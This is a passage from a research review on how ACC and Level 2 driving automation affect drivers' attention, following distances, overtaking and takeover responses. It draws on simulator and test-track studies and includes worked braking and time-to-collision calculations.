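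A third explanation is that traffic relieves boredom. Liu and colleagues suggest that a steady speed makes the journey monotonous and encourages people to do something else. Traffic could restore attention by giving drivers something to watch, even if they did not think the risk had changed. The Leeds drivers' lower PERCLOS in heavy traffic is consistent with this, though watching a film can distort that measure.

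### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one feature of traffic at a time. Vehicles on the far side of a solid barrier would add movement with hardly any risk. If drivers looked ahead more when those vehicles appeared, that would support visual capture or relief from boredom. A credible warning of debris somewhere on an empty road would add risk without anything to see. If drivers watched the road more after that warning, they would be responding to their judgement of the danger.

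Researchers could test the role of the car's movement by comparing dense traffic at a constant speed with equally dense traffic that keeps speeding up and slowing down. They should also record whether drivers look up before the car brakes or just after.

Boredom would be a good explanation for the traffic effect if stimulation unrelated to danger, such as spoken messages, made drivers watch an empty road as much as traffic does. Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*. They added spoken versions of road-sign messages to monotonous, partially automated driving to see whether these also helped with parts of driving unrelated to the messages.

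The answer matters for safety because a driver who judges risk well might also watch for dangers that are not yet visible, while one who responds only to movement, braking or stimulation would have no reason to look up on an empty road.

### The problem with quiet roads

On an empty motorway, drivers supervising the automation may have nothing to watch until they reach a stopped vehicle. When the Leeds drivers used automation in light traffic, at most 54% of their fixations were on the road centre, though some of the rest were on mirrors and instruments.

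Paying less attention on quiet roads can be reasonable if they have fewer hazards. In an invented example, a busy road has three hazards every 1,000 kilometres and drivers miss 10% of them, while a quiet road has one and drivers miss 30%. Drivers then miss 0.3 hazards per 1,000 kilometres on both roads, but they are three times as likely to miss any given hazard on the quiet one. No study has measured how well drivers match their attention to the real distribution of hazards.

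A stopped vehicle is also harder to deal with than a slightly slower one. At 70 mph, a driver reaches a stopped car 200 metres away in 6.4 seconds. In the earlier example, the driver took 10.5 seconds to reach a car doing 60 mph, even though it was only 47 metres ahead. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 0.7 g, the car needs about 118 metres to stop. To stop in time, the driver therefore has to notice the stopped car within about 2.6 seconds after it comes into view at 200 metres.

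The cues that usually bring drivers' eyes back may arrive too late or not at all. If ACC fails to detect the stopped car, the driver does not feel any braking, and a car that is already stationary may show no brake lights. That leaves the growing size of its image:

rate of growth ≈ vehicle width × closing speed ÷ distance²

The image of a car 1.8 metres wide grows by only 0.08 degrees per second at 200 metres. At 50 metres it grows 16 times as fast, but the driver is then 1.6 seconds from impact. Morando notes that people are worse at detecting this growth in the corner of the eye, so a driver looking down at a screen would probably notice it even later. In two fatal crashes in the United States in 2024, Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles on highways at night.

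Morando reasonably argues that not every glance away is dangerous. There may be no threat ahead when a driver looks away from the road, and ACC makes critical situations less frequent by keeping a safe gap. Drivers may also respond well when traffic gives them early clues. These arguments are less reassuring for a stationary car on a quiet road, which the automation may not be able to handle and which drivers may get no early clues about.

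Safety on quiet roads therefore depends heavily on the length of drivers' longest glances away. In the Mercedes data, about half of the periods of touchscreen use above 100 km/h with Level 2 included a glance of more than two seconds. A glance that long, beginning just as the stopped car came into view, would use up most of the 2.6 seconds available.

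## How do following distances and overtaking change?

Looking away from the road for long is more dangerous when the car ahead is close. In the main Leeds experiment, automation reduced close approaches in light traffic but made no clear difference in heavy traffic. Both results could be due to how ACC controls the gap, regardless of how attentive the drivers were.

### Why a fixed headway helps less when traffic surges

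Drivers don't keep a constant distance from the vehicle ahead. *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (Louw, Goncalves and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which drivers typically kept a gap of 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, depending on speed, traffic and the type of road. If a driver averages 1.5 seconds but drifts between 1.0 and 2.0, the gap at 70 mph varies from 31 to 63 metres. In steady traffic, adaptive cruise control (ACC) set to 1.5 seconds keeps the gap close to 47 metres, which removes the shortest gaps without changing the average.

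*Driving with and without automation on the motorway* (2020) reports this pattern on a motorway near Wolfsburg, Germany, in the winter of 2016–17. Most of the participants drove a 95-kilometre route twice, once by hand and once in a prototype with conditional automation. Among those with usable recordings, average gaps ranged from 35 to 41 metres by hand and from 36 to 41 metres with automation. But an observer in the car recorded gaps of less than one second almost seven times as often when participants drove by hand. The observer knew which mode the car was in, and all the drives took place outside rush hours.

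In surging traffic, ACC also has to brake about as hard as the vehicle ahead. If two cars start at the same speed and brake at the same moment, the gap shrinks as follows:

gap lost = ½ × (braking of the car ahead − braking of the follower) × time²

For example, suppose a car is following another at 70 mph with a headway of 1.5 seconds, or about 47 metres. The car ahead brakes at 0.3 g for three seconds, which slows it to about 50 mph. The follower's ACC reacts at once but can brake at no more than 0.2 g, the limit of the Leeds car. After three seconds, the gap has fallen to about 42.5 metres and the follower is closing at about 2.9 metres per second, so the time-to-collision is about 14 seconds. The table compares this with three other followers in the same situation.

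| Follower | Gap after three seconds | Closing speed | Time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC, brakes at once at 0.2 g | 42.5 m | 2.9 m/s | 14 s |
| ACC, brakes one second late at 0.2 g | 37.6 m | 4.9 m/s | 8 s |
| Driver, brakes one second late at 0.3 g | 39.5 m | 2.9 m/s | 13 s |
| ACC, brakes at once at 0.3 g | 47 m | 0 | None |

An ACC system that brakes gently but immediately does about as well as a driver who brakes harder but a second later. This could be why the automated car and the manual drivers at Leeds performed about equally in heavy traffic. An ACC system that can brake harder would keep more of the advantage of braking sooner.

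The choice of measure also affects how safe the following distance appears. In the first row, the follower has slowed to about 57 mph, so the smaller gap is now a headway of 1.7 seconds. That headway is longer than before, but the time-to-collision has gone from indicating no danger to below the 20-second threshold used at Leeds.

Unless the driver intervenes, the margins in the three ACC rows depend on the controller, the speed setting and the choice of lane, so they cannot measure the driver's vigilance.

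### Headways on real roads

Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions*, cite four field trials, published between 2005 and 2017, that found longer headways with ACC on than with it off. They warn that the difference may reflect when the system was in use, since drivers tended to use it in light or medium traffic, at fairly high speeds and in situations without obvious danger. Easy conditions could therefore explain some of the longer headways, as well as some of the longer glances away in studies of Level 2 cars.

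Other studies disagree on how ACC affects headway. Louw and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis in which drivers' shortest headways became shorter with ACC, a 2014 study by Piccinini and others in which experienced users kept longer headways, and a 1997 study by Stanton and others that found no change.

Different headway settings may explain part of the disagreement. The BMW that Varotto and colleagues used offered headways of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2 seconds, which range from 31 to 69 metres at 70 mph. A driver who normally follows at 1.5 seconds would move closer with the shortest setting and further back with the longest, so ACC has no single effect on following distance.

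Nearly all of these results concern ACC alone. A Level 2 car controls its following distance in much the same way, so its headways should be similar at the same setting. But drivers may use the two systems in different traffic, which would change their average headways.

### When drivers switch ACC off

Driver interventions are better evidence of supervision than following distance, because a driver who overrules the ACC must have noticed something and disagreed with what the car was doing. Varotto, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2014), in *Human Factors of Automated Driving*, reviewed why drivers gave up control of older ACC systems, which did not work below 30 km/h. In dense traffic, drivers switched ACC off to follow more closely. In moderately dense traffic, they wanted full control, for example to overtake. They also intervened to adjust their speed before changing lanes, make room for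 merging vehicles, or avoid illegally passing a slower vehicle on the wrong side.

Newer ACC systems work in stop-and-go traffic. In the summer of 2015, 23 BMW employees who had no part in developing such a system drove a car equipped with it on the A99 motorway in Munich during peak hours. They always had to steer. The researchers asked them to drive as they normally would and to use ACC whenever they thought it appropriate. Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2017) report in *Resuming manual control or not?* that ACC was in control about 84% of the time.

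Over the 35.5 kilometres the researchers analysed, drivers switched ACC off 119 times and overrode it with the accelerator 207 times. That is about 14 interventions per driver, or one every 2.5 kilometres. The speeds in the table are the researchers' model estimates for the seconds after drivers switched ACC off.

| Vehicles per kilometre of lane | Switch-offs | Accelerator overrides | Speed after switch-off |
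|---|---|---|---|
| Under 11 | 36 | 63 | Fell from 126 to 105 km/h in 8 s |
| 11–22 | 50 | 96 | Fell from 102 to 83 km/h in 9 s |
| Over 22 | 33 | 48 | Fell from 44 to 34 km/h in 4 s |

The Leeds experiment's heavy traffic would belong in the middle row if it was moving at 50 to 70 mph. The counts also depend on how long drivers spent in each kind of traffic, so they do not show that drivers intervened most readily at that density.

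Drivers often switched ACC off before it had brought the car as close to the vehicle ahead as its setting allowed. The 2017 analysis covered 55 switch-offs with a vehicle ahead and no lane change within ten seconds. In 86% of these cases, the headway was still longer than the setting, and in 80% the car was travelling faster than the vehicle ahead. Drivers were also more likely to switch ACC off when they could expect other vehicles to cut in, or when they were about to leave the motorway.

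About three-quarters of accelerator overrides happened while the car was slowing down, and nearly half came within seven seconds of the driver switching on ACC. These drivers apparently wanted to go faster than the system allowed.

Both kinds of intervention suggest that the drivers were watching the traffic and comparing the car's behaviour with what they would have done. However, they had to keep looking ahead to steer, which a Level 2 driver does not have to do. Drivers also varied widely in how often they intervened. One never used the accelerator to override ACC, while another did so 43 times.

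Most interventions were not emergencies. Varotto and colleagues (2017) cite an earlier trial by Viti and others in which drivers braked lightly in 65–70% of the cases where they switched off adaptive cruise control (ACC), and braked hard in only 5–10%. In another trial, by Xiong and Boyle, drivers braked to take over in 56% of near-crashes and 7% of low-risk situations. They may have noticed more than 56% of the near-crashes, since an attentive driver could have let ACC finish braking.

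### Following by hand after automation

Drivers may also follow more closely after they take back control. In the Munich drives, the gap in the densest traffic shrank from 22.8 to 17.6 metres within two seconds of drivers switching off ACC, but the car was also slowing down. At the speeds in the table, the time gap went from about 1.8 seconds to between 1.4 and 1.9, so it may hardly have changed. Drivers who switch off ACC while closing on a slower vehicle would lose some distance anyway.

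Louw and colleagues looked for a longer-lasting effect in the Leeds simulator. They analysed data from 28 people who drove on an urban road with a 40 mph limit. The participants first followed a car manually, then alternated between automated and manual following in periods of about five minutes. The automation kept a headway of 0.5 seconds in some periods and 1.5 seconds in others. During automated driving, one group could look around freely, while the other searched for arrows on a touchscreen.

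Drivers' average headway fell from 3.78 seconds in the first manual drive to 2.7 seconds in the later ones. It fell more after the car, while driving itself, had followed at 0.5 seconds than after it had followed at 1.5 seconds.

| Before taking back control | Average fall in headway from the first manual drive |
|---|---|
| Car followed at 0.5 seconds | 1.25 s |
| Car followed at 1.5 seconds | 0.90 s |
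| A vehicle was ahead at the takeover | 1.23 s |
| No vehicle was ahead at the takeover | 0.92 s |

The total fall in headway probably exaggerates the effect of automation. Louw and colleagues acknowledge that the first headway was unusually long, and everyone did that drive first. Drivers may have followed more closely later because they had become used to the simulator. Without a group that drove by hand throughout, the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of automation.

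The difference between drivers' own headways after the two automated settings is better evidence, because the researchers varied the order of the settings. That difference was 0.35 seconds, or about six metres at 40 mph. Drivers moved towards the car's behaviour, but even after the shorter setting they followed at about 2.5 seconds, five times the headway the car had kept.

The touchscreen made no difference to how much drivers shortened their headways. Louw and colleagues suggest that drivers may have noticed the car ahead out of the corner of the eye or in short glances. The result also does not rule out practice in the simulator as a cause of the shorter headways, because practice would have affected both groups equally.

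Drivers disliked the 0.5-second headway, and 84% disagreed that the car had kept a safe distance. Nearly all correctly said that they did not keep the same distance as the car when they drove afterwards, but their judgements of whether their driving had changed did not match how they actually drove. Louw and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep longer headways, partly because drivers may not notice how short ones affect their driving.

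An earlier German simulator experiment on automated convoys, which Louw and colleagues cite in support, did include a group that drove by hand throughout. The automated cars travelled 0.3 seconds behind the vehicle in front, about eight metres at 100 km/h. After 33 kilometres in the convoy, drivers kept an average headway of 2.1 seconds when they drove by hand again, down from 2.7 beforehand. The manual group's headway did not fall, so practice is an unlikely explanation. The convoy drivers' headways recovered over about ten kilometres, or six minutes at 100 km/h.

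There is therefore reasonable evidence that very short automated headways make people follow more closely for a few minutes afterwards. It is much less clear whether headways of 1.5 seconds or more have the same effect. The likely cause is also different from underload. A driver who has got used to a short gap, or learned that nothing bad happened at that distance, could follow too closely while fully alert.

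### The effort of overtaking

The Leeds drivers tended to stay in the middle lane with automation, apparently to avoid switching it off and on again each time they overtook. Overtaking might not have seemed worth the trouble because it would often have saved little time. A driver who wants to travel at 70 mph but stays behind a car doing 65 mph for five miles loses about 20 seconds. Behind a lorry doing 56 mph, the delay is just over a minute. A driver on an imaginary, leisurely trip might accept either delay, even if someone in a hurry might overtake both vehicles.

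Drivers who brake to switch off the automation before overtaking lose speed that they will need to get past. The Munich drivers used the brake 84% of the times they switched off, although a button was available. The Leeds drivers could avoid losing speed this way by using a button or turning the wheel.

With ACC alone, drivers can change lanes without switching anything off, because they are already steering. If drivers overtake less because switching off the automation takes effort, ACC should reduce overtaking less than the Leeds system did. The field trials partly support this. Varotto and colleagues (2020) cite one in which drivers with ACC spent more time in the middle and fast lanes and changed lanes earlier to avoid slower vehicles. Changing lanes early keeps the ACC from braking, which may have given drivers more reason to plan ahead.

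But Varotto and colleagues (2017) also cite a trial that suggests drivers are more patient with ACC, since they followed the vehicle ahead for twice as long as when driving manually. Both findings could be true if drivers avoided slow vehicles they saw in time but stayed behind the ones they reached. Either result could also be due to drivers' habit of using ACC in easy traffic.

In a 2015 on-road experiment by Pereira and others, described in the 2017 analysis, lane changes accounted for only 13% of ACC switch-offs, compared with 51% for leaving the motorway. In another 22%, the vehicle ahead had changed lanes or someone had cut in. The Munich analysis adds little on this point because Varotto and colleagues left out switch-offs close to a lane change when they studied drivers' reasons.

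### Whether staying behind is a decision

A driver who stays behind a slow vehicle may have decided that overtaking isn't worth the effort, or may have stopped thinking about the traffic. In *Tactical Driving Behavior With Different Levels of Automation*, Kircher, Larsson and Hultgren (2014) tested how drivers make such choices by having 30 people drive a simulator by hand, by hand while deliberately following another car, with ACC, and with ACC plus automatic steering. The drivers had to respond to three fairly common traffic events.

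Drivers usually left the automation on if they thought it could handle an event, and usually took over before it reached its limits if they thought it could not. They also handled the events differently with automation than without it. Kircher and colleagues concluded that drivers made informed choices and accepted automated driving as a different kind of task.

The experimenters expected people who trusted the automation more to be more inclined to wait for it to act. They found no such link, but nearly everyone's trust was high, which would make a link hard to detect.

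These results are evidence against general passivity. By the same logic, a driver behind a slow lorry may leave the automation on because it can handle the situation, where a manual driver would overtake. This saves effort but takes a little longer. It becomes a problem only if the driver also stops watching for events that the automation cannot handle, and the number of lane changes does not measure this.

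### Cars that change lanes by themselves

The Wolfsburg prototype handled overtaking for the driver. When it caught up with a vehicle moving below the chosen speed, it checked the lanes on both sides, displayed its next manoeuvre to the driver, and overtook. If there was no safe opening, it waited until one appeared or until it no longer needed to pass.

With automation, average speed was lower for seven of the 12 drivers with complete recordings and higher for the other five. Those who drove fast by hand slowed down, while slower drivers sped up. Speed also varied less for ten of the 12. In the Leeds result, by contrast, drivers with automation took longer on average. A car that overtakes by itself can apparently avoid much of this delay, at least outside rush hours, though 12 drivers are too few to rule out a modest loss of speed.

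The observer recorded eight dangerous or hesitant lane changes, all when people were driving by hand. But the prototype did not recognise when other drivers wanted to merge, so it did not make room for them, and it took so long to overtake that it held up cars behind. Some drivers felt guilty about this. Users of older ACC systems sometimes intervened to let someone in, and drivers have a reason to keep intervening if the car cannot make room itself.

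The experiment does not show whether drivers became more willing to overtake, because the car made that decision. A safety driver sat in the front passenger seat, and the participants did not have to supervise the car as they would a Level 2 car.

Some Level 2 cars now on sale can also change lanes, either when the driver uses the indicator or on their own. The driver no longer has to switch the automation off and on again, but still has to check that the lane is clear and that the car is moving into a large enough gap. That effort may discourage some drivers from changing lanes.

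Automatic lane changing will probably help most in light traffic, where openings are common. In heavy traffic, a cautious system may wait a long time, and a driver who knows how to find a gap may prefer to take over. The Leeds drivers' reluctance was strongest in heavy traffic, so a test would be most useful there, but the Wolfsburg drives avoided those conditions.

### Calm, passivity or a leisurely trip

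Automation might make people calmer, so that they feel less need to get ahead. The controller produced the steadier speeds and rarer close following in the Wolfsburg drives, so these do not show that the drivers were calmer. Drivers in one ACC trial moved into faster lanes, which fits poorly with a general loss of interest in making progress. The Leeds drivers' slower heartbeat does not settle the question either.

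Passivity could also explain the Leeds lane data, but drivers in Munich intervened often, and those in Kircher and colleagues' experiment usually took over when they expected trouble. Neither finding shows what people do after months with a Level 2 car, and steering kept the Munich drivers involved.

A more serious objection is that the simulated trip was leisurely. Drivers in a simulator have no appointment to miss, and the Leeds team encouraged them to use the automation. On real roads, people can choose automation for the trips on which they don't mind staying in lane, and this freedom may affect the results. In *Automation and the nature of driving*, a 2013 doctoral thesis at Lund University, drivers responded more slowly with automation in a simulator, but drivers in a field trial responded faster to vehicles cutting in when ACC was on. The thesis suggests that the field-trial drivers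 used ACC in different circumstances from those the simulator imposed.

The simplest explanation for the Leeds result is therefore that switching took effort and drivers were in no hurry, since this doesn't require any change in their mood or alertness. Researchers could test it by giving the same people a bonus for arriving early on some drives and letting them overtake with a flick of the indicator on others. If effort was the obstacle, the easier control should bring overtaking back up even when drivers are in no hurry. If drivers had become passive, neither change should make much difference.

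Reluctance to overtake could still contribute to underload, whatever its cause. Once a car steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, deciding when to change lanes is one of the few active tasks left to the driver. Drivers no longer perform that task when they stay behind a lorry for miles or when the car overtakes by itself.

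## Can supervising drivers respond in time, and does traffic matter?

A driver who seldom overtakes and often looks away can still be safe if they step in whenever the car cannot handle a situation. At Level 2 they may have to step in without a warning, because the car cannot warn them of something it has not detected. Yet most evidence on how drivers respond comes from conditional automation, in which the car alerts the driver first, according to *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021).

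### Braking later when the car ahead brakes

*Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?* (Merat and Jamson, 2009) reports an early Leeds experiment that compared the same people's reactions when driving by hand and when supervising. The 39 participants drove two similar 18-kilometre stretches of simulated urban road. On one stretch, the car steered, held 40 mph and stayed two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The experimenters asked drivers to take their hands and feet off the controls, reminded them to oversee the driving at all times, and explained that the car could manage only gentle manoeuvres. It could brake at up to 0.25 g, and an alarm sounded when avoiding a collision required harder braking.

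Three times on each stretch, the car ahead braked at about 0.6 g near a junction. Drivers had about three seconds' warning from traffic lights changing, an oncoming car starting to turn across the road, or a car pulling out from the left.

People driving by hand braked an average of 0.4 seconds after the car ahead. When supervising the automation, they took 1.9 seconds, and by then the car ahead had slowed from 40 mph to about 15. They also came closer to hitting it, with a shortest time-to-collision of 1.44 seconds, compared with 1.82 by hand.

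Some drivers may have been waiting for the alarm. At the traffic lights, 20 of the 39 braked only after it sounded, and nearly all did the same when a car pulled out from the left. They knew about the alarm and knew that the car could brake gently by itself, so they had some reason to wait. Merat and Jamson accept that late braking could reflect too much trust in the automation as well as poor situation awareness. A foot resting on the floor also takes longer to reach the brake.

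The controller accounts for part of the smaller safety margin under automation, because it followed at two seconds. People driving by hand must have started further back, since their shortest headway during these events averaged 2.54 seconds. This difference doesn't explain the later braking under automation, because the manual drivers braked sooner even though they had more time before they needed to.

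### Failures that drivers expect

Supervising drivers can react as quickly as people driving manually when they expect trouble. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two simulator experiments, one with 24 participants and one with 27. The participants, mostly students, knew that the automation might fail or switch off. They drove on urban roads in sessions of six to 12 minutes and had to intervene about once every three minutes. The table compares manual driving with supervising a car that controlled both steering and speed.

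| Event | By hand | Supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks towards the road: average time to brake | 3.74 s | 3.83 s |
| Stop sign appears on the screen: average time to brake | 0.93 s | 0.87 s |
| Car ahead brakes hard: average time to brake | 1.53 s | 1.01 s |
| Drivers who ran at least one red light | 4 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

Supervising drivers braked faster behind another car, but they were not necessarily more alert. They were 21 metres behind it when it braked, compared with 40 metres when driving by hand, and people with longer gaps tended to brake later. All five collisions with this car happened when drivers had ACC alone and still had to steer, so steering did not guarantee that they were ready to brake.

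The red lights were harder because nothing new appeared on the road. The car slowed to 11 km/h as usual, then its automation switched off without warning 12 to 20 metres before the junction. At that speed, drivers had about 4 to 6.5 seconds before reaching the line, and a third of them crossed it at one or both failures. People driving by hand had to stop for every red light on the route, so they had more chances to make this mistake but made it less often.

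To notice such a failure, a driver has to compare what the car is doing with what it should be doing. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study that included a malfunction in a bend, concludes that people are generally unsuited to this kind of monitoring without help.

The quick reactions in the other events are probably close to the best that supervising drivers can manage, because failures came so often. But in a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and others, cited by de Winter and colleagues, the automation failed just before a curve while drivers were busy with a task on a display, and all of them left the road.

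Knowing when to expect a failure also helps drivers respond. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise situations in which the automation would predictably fail. They monitored the car differently before these situations than before unpredictable failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

Drivers find it difficult to keep expecting trouble from a car that has driven faultlessly for half an hour. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on developing driving automation. On a Swedish test track, each supervised a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a stationary obstacle about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. Drivers could have glimpsed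 the obstacle earlier from a bend, about 11 seconds before they would reach it.

The first 30 people received little guidance. The researchers told them the car could drive itself for the whole trip, but that they should still supervise it. Eleven of them looked away for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself for this group, so nobody hit the obstacle.

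The other 76 people received clearer instructions, and reminders if they looked away too much. Sixty of them also had half an hour of training, with videos, on what the car could not do, such as detect some objects on the road. This time the car did not brake, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle, which was either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds.

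Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes either. Among the trained drivers, nine of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to.

Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed the videos of the 76 drivers to find out when each reacted. Of those who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. The differences between drivers were closely related to how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle.

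| Trust in the car | Drivers | Crashes | Typical start of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 | 1.1 s before the obstacle |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | Not reported |
| Low | 26 | 0 | 1.9 s before the obstacle |

Many of those who crashed had expected the car to act. One driver had been about to steer but held back, thinking the car would avoid the bag. An earlier failure did not always correct this belief. Sixteen of the drivers had experienced the car drifting into the next lane 15 minutes before the obstacle. Six of them let it drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag.

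To avoid an unexpected obstacle, the driver therefore has to look at the road and also realise, early enough to act, that the car will not respond.

Attention earlier in the drive still mattered. Just before the obstacle came into view, drivers who later crashed were looking at the road about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for the others. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis by Tivesten and others in which 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the half-hour drive. But a gaze unusually concentrated on the road centre was also a sign of higher risk, so the higher percent road centre in heavy traffic in the Leeds study does not necessarily mean that drivers were readier to act.

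Shrinking attentional capacity does not explain the crashes well, because drivers with little trust in the car had been just as inactive for half an hour and none of them crashed. They may have supervised more actively, but a mistaken expectation among the drivers who crashed explains the difference more directly.

Drivers may also lose some coordination between eyes and hands when they stop steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and others in which drivers looked further ahead more often when the car steered. But after taking over, they swerved more widely and had a shorter time-to-collision than when they drove manually throughout.

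The 28% crash rate is a poor estimate of the rate on public roads. With 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 39%. The test was also artificial, since there was no other traffic, researchers sat in the car, and hitting a rubbish bag is not very frightening. Two of the first five drivers to hit it said they had decided not to intervene. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers. No one drove the route manually, so the experiment does not show how many people would have hit the obstacle without automation.

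### Taking over in traffic after a warning

The test track had no traffic, so its results cannot show how traffic density affects drivers' responses. The best evidence on this comes from simulator studies of conditional automation, in which drivers did not have to watch the road.

In an experiment published in 2016, researchers at the Technical University of Munich had 72 people ride in a car that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. Half were young (average age 23) and half were older (average age 67). About every six minutes, the car beeped twice and switched its automation off, just as a broken-down vehicle appeared 233 metres ahead in the same lane. Drivers had seven seconds to avoid it. Each person did this three times, with 0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre in the neighbouring lanes.

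| Vehicles per kilometre of lane | Average time to start steering or braking | Average shortest time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.57 s | 2.77 s |
| 10 | 3.42 s | 1.72 s |
| 20 | 3.51 s | 1.59 s |

Drivers put their hands on the wheel equally quickly at every traffic density, so the extra time they took in traffic probably went on looking around and choosing what to do. Taking time to look is sensible, but drivers also swerved harder in the densest traffic than on the empty road, and they crashed more often at both 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre than with no traffic. The researchers estimated the risk of a crash in traffic at more than about 10%.

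The average driver had enough room to stop. Responding after 3.51 seconds at 120 km/h, they would be about 116 metres from the obstacle, and braking at 0.7 g takes about 81 metres. But a driver one standard deviation slower would start braking only 76 metres away, too late to stop by braking alone.

Changing lanes was possible but difficult. The simulator placed a gap beside the car, but at 20 vehicles per kilometre a car that moved into it had only about 20 metres in front and 20 behind. Braking to gain time made the lane change harder because the gap was travelling at 120 km/h. A driver who braked at 4.4 metres per second squared for two seconds would drop back about nine metres and end up 32 km/h slower than the traffic in the next lane.

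Increasing traffic beyond 10 vehicles per kilometre made no significant difference. The Munich study did not test light traffic like that in the main Leeds experiment, about 4.4 vehicles per kilometre, so it is unclear whether a takeover at that density would be as easy as on an empty road.

Half of the Munich drivers were playing Twenty Questions when the warning came. The game had no clear effect on how soon they steered or braked, though it may have slightly reduced their shortest time-to-collision. One 79-year-old missed the warning while playing.

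### Traffic also makes emergencies harder for manual drivers

Slower and rougher responses in traffic could also occur without automation, so a comparison with manual driving is useful. *How Traffic Situations and Non-Driving Related Tasks Affect the Take-Over Quality* (Radlmayr, Gold and colleagues, 2014) made this comparison with 48 BMW employees in three groups of 16. One group drove by hand and sometimes did a memory task. The other two had conditional automation and did either the memory task or a visual search task on a screen. Everyone heard the same warning tone seven seconds before reaching a crash that blocked their lane.

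The table compares two events in the middle lane, one with empty lanes on both sides and one with traffic on both sides so dense that drivers could at first only brake.

| Group | Time to act, empty lanes | Time to act, full lanes | Drivers who crashed, full lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | 1.87 s | 2.32 s | 4 of 16 |
| Automation and memory task | 2.41 s | 2.92 s | 3 of 16 |
| Automation and visual task | 2.21 s | 2.71 s | 8 of 16 |

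Traffic delayed responses in all three groups by about half a second. Automation added 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, with or without traffic. The traffic delay therefore reflects a harder decision and does not depend on drivers having had too little to do beforehand.

Manual drivers crashed about as often as those with automation and a memory task, although they started to act sooner. Those who had been looking at a screen crashed most. Each group had only 16 people, so a few crashes make a large difference, but the results suggest that dense traffic leaves drivers less room to recover after looking away.

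*Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance* (Gold, 2016), a doctoral thesis, analyses 753 takeovers from six simulator experiments, the largest set of such data in this report. Traffic density was among the most important predictors of how well drivers took over, along with the time available, practice and age. The mental load of a side activity mattered much less. Models built from these data also predicted most of the results of four experiments by other researchers.

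This supports the finding that density matters, but it is not fully independent evidence. One of the six experiments varied traffic density and another compared memory and visual tasks, so the pool probably includes the two experiments above. All six used simulators. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* that researchers do not know how far simulator findings about degraded driving after automation apply to real roads.

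### From warned takeovers to supervision

Warned takeovers cover only part of a supervising driver's job. The whole response can be written as:

time left to act = time until impact − time to notice the hazard − time to realise that the car will not respond − time to choose a manoeuvre

Because an alert from the car largely spares drivers from having to notice a problem and realise they must act, the Munich results mainly measure how traffic affects the choice of manoeuvre. That effect should apply to supervising drivers too, since manual drivers also took longer in traffic. The total times may not apply, because a supervising driver who is already watching the road may choose faster than someone who has just looked up from a screen, but may also lose seconds waiting for the car to act.

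Suppose a supervising driver at 120 km/h sees a stopped car seven seconds ahead and waits two seconds for the automation to brake. If the driver then takes as long to choose as the Munich participants, 2.4 seconds (80 metres) remain on an empty road and 1.5 seconds (50 metres) in dense traffic. Braking at 0.7 g, the car needs about 80 metres to stop, so the driver would have just enough room on the empty road but not in traffic.

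A warning can prevent that hesitation. In later tests by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology, drivers responded more safely to the test-track obstacle when conditional automation asked them to take over beforehand than when they had been supervising. A Level 2 car can give such a warning only for hazards it detects.

### Whether extra attention makes up for a harder decision

In the main Leeds experiment, supervising drivers looked at the road more in heavy traffic, which should help them notice a hazard sooner. Whether they gain enough time to offset the harder decision depends on how often and how long they look away:

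average delay from looking away = share of time looking away × average wait until the eyes return

The Leeds averages for percent road centre with automation were at least 40% in light traffic and at most 68% in heavy traffic, so heavier traffic raised them by at most 28 percentage points. If drivers who are looking away take two seconds on average to look back, the extra attention saves at most 0.56 seconds, which is less than the 0.9 seconds that traffic added to takeovers in Munich. It could offset that delay only if drivers took more than three seconds to look back, or if traffic also made their glances away much shorter.

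This estimate combines different people and different kinds of automation, and it counts every glance away from the road centre as inattention. Still, it suggests that extra attention in heavy traffic may not fully make up for the harder takeover.

None of the experiments described here measured how traffic affects both attention and takeovers in the same drivers. The Leeds team recorded attention in light and heavy traffic but staged no emergencies. The Munich researchers staged emergencies and recorded gaze, but the traffic changed too often between emergencies for them to compare gaze at different densities. DeGuzman recorded gaze and takeovers, but compared types of failure instead of levels of traffic.

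Empty lanes on the Swedish test track may have prevented many crashes. All 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle steered around it, and only six also braked. Drivers with high trust typically began to steer about 21 metres from the obstacle, 1.1 seconds before reaching it at 70 km/h. Stopping from that speed at 0.7 g takes about 27 metres, so if other vehicles had filled the next lane, these drivers could not have stopped in time. Drivers with low trust typically began to steer at 37 metres, where braking alone would still have been enough.

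## Do films, games and phones relieve underload or add risk?

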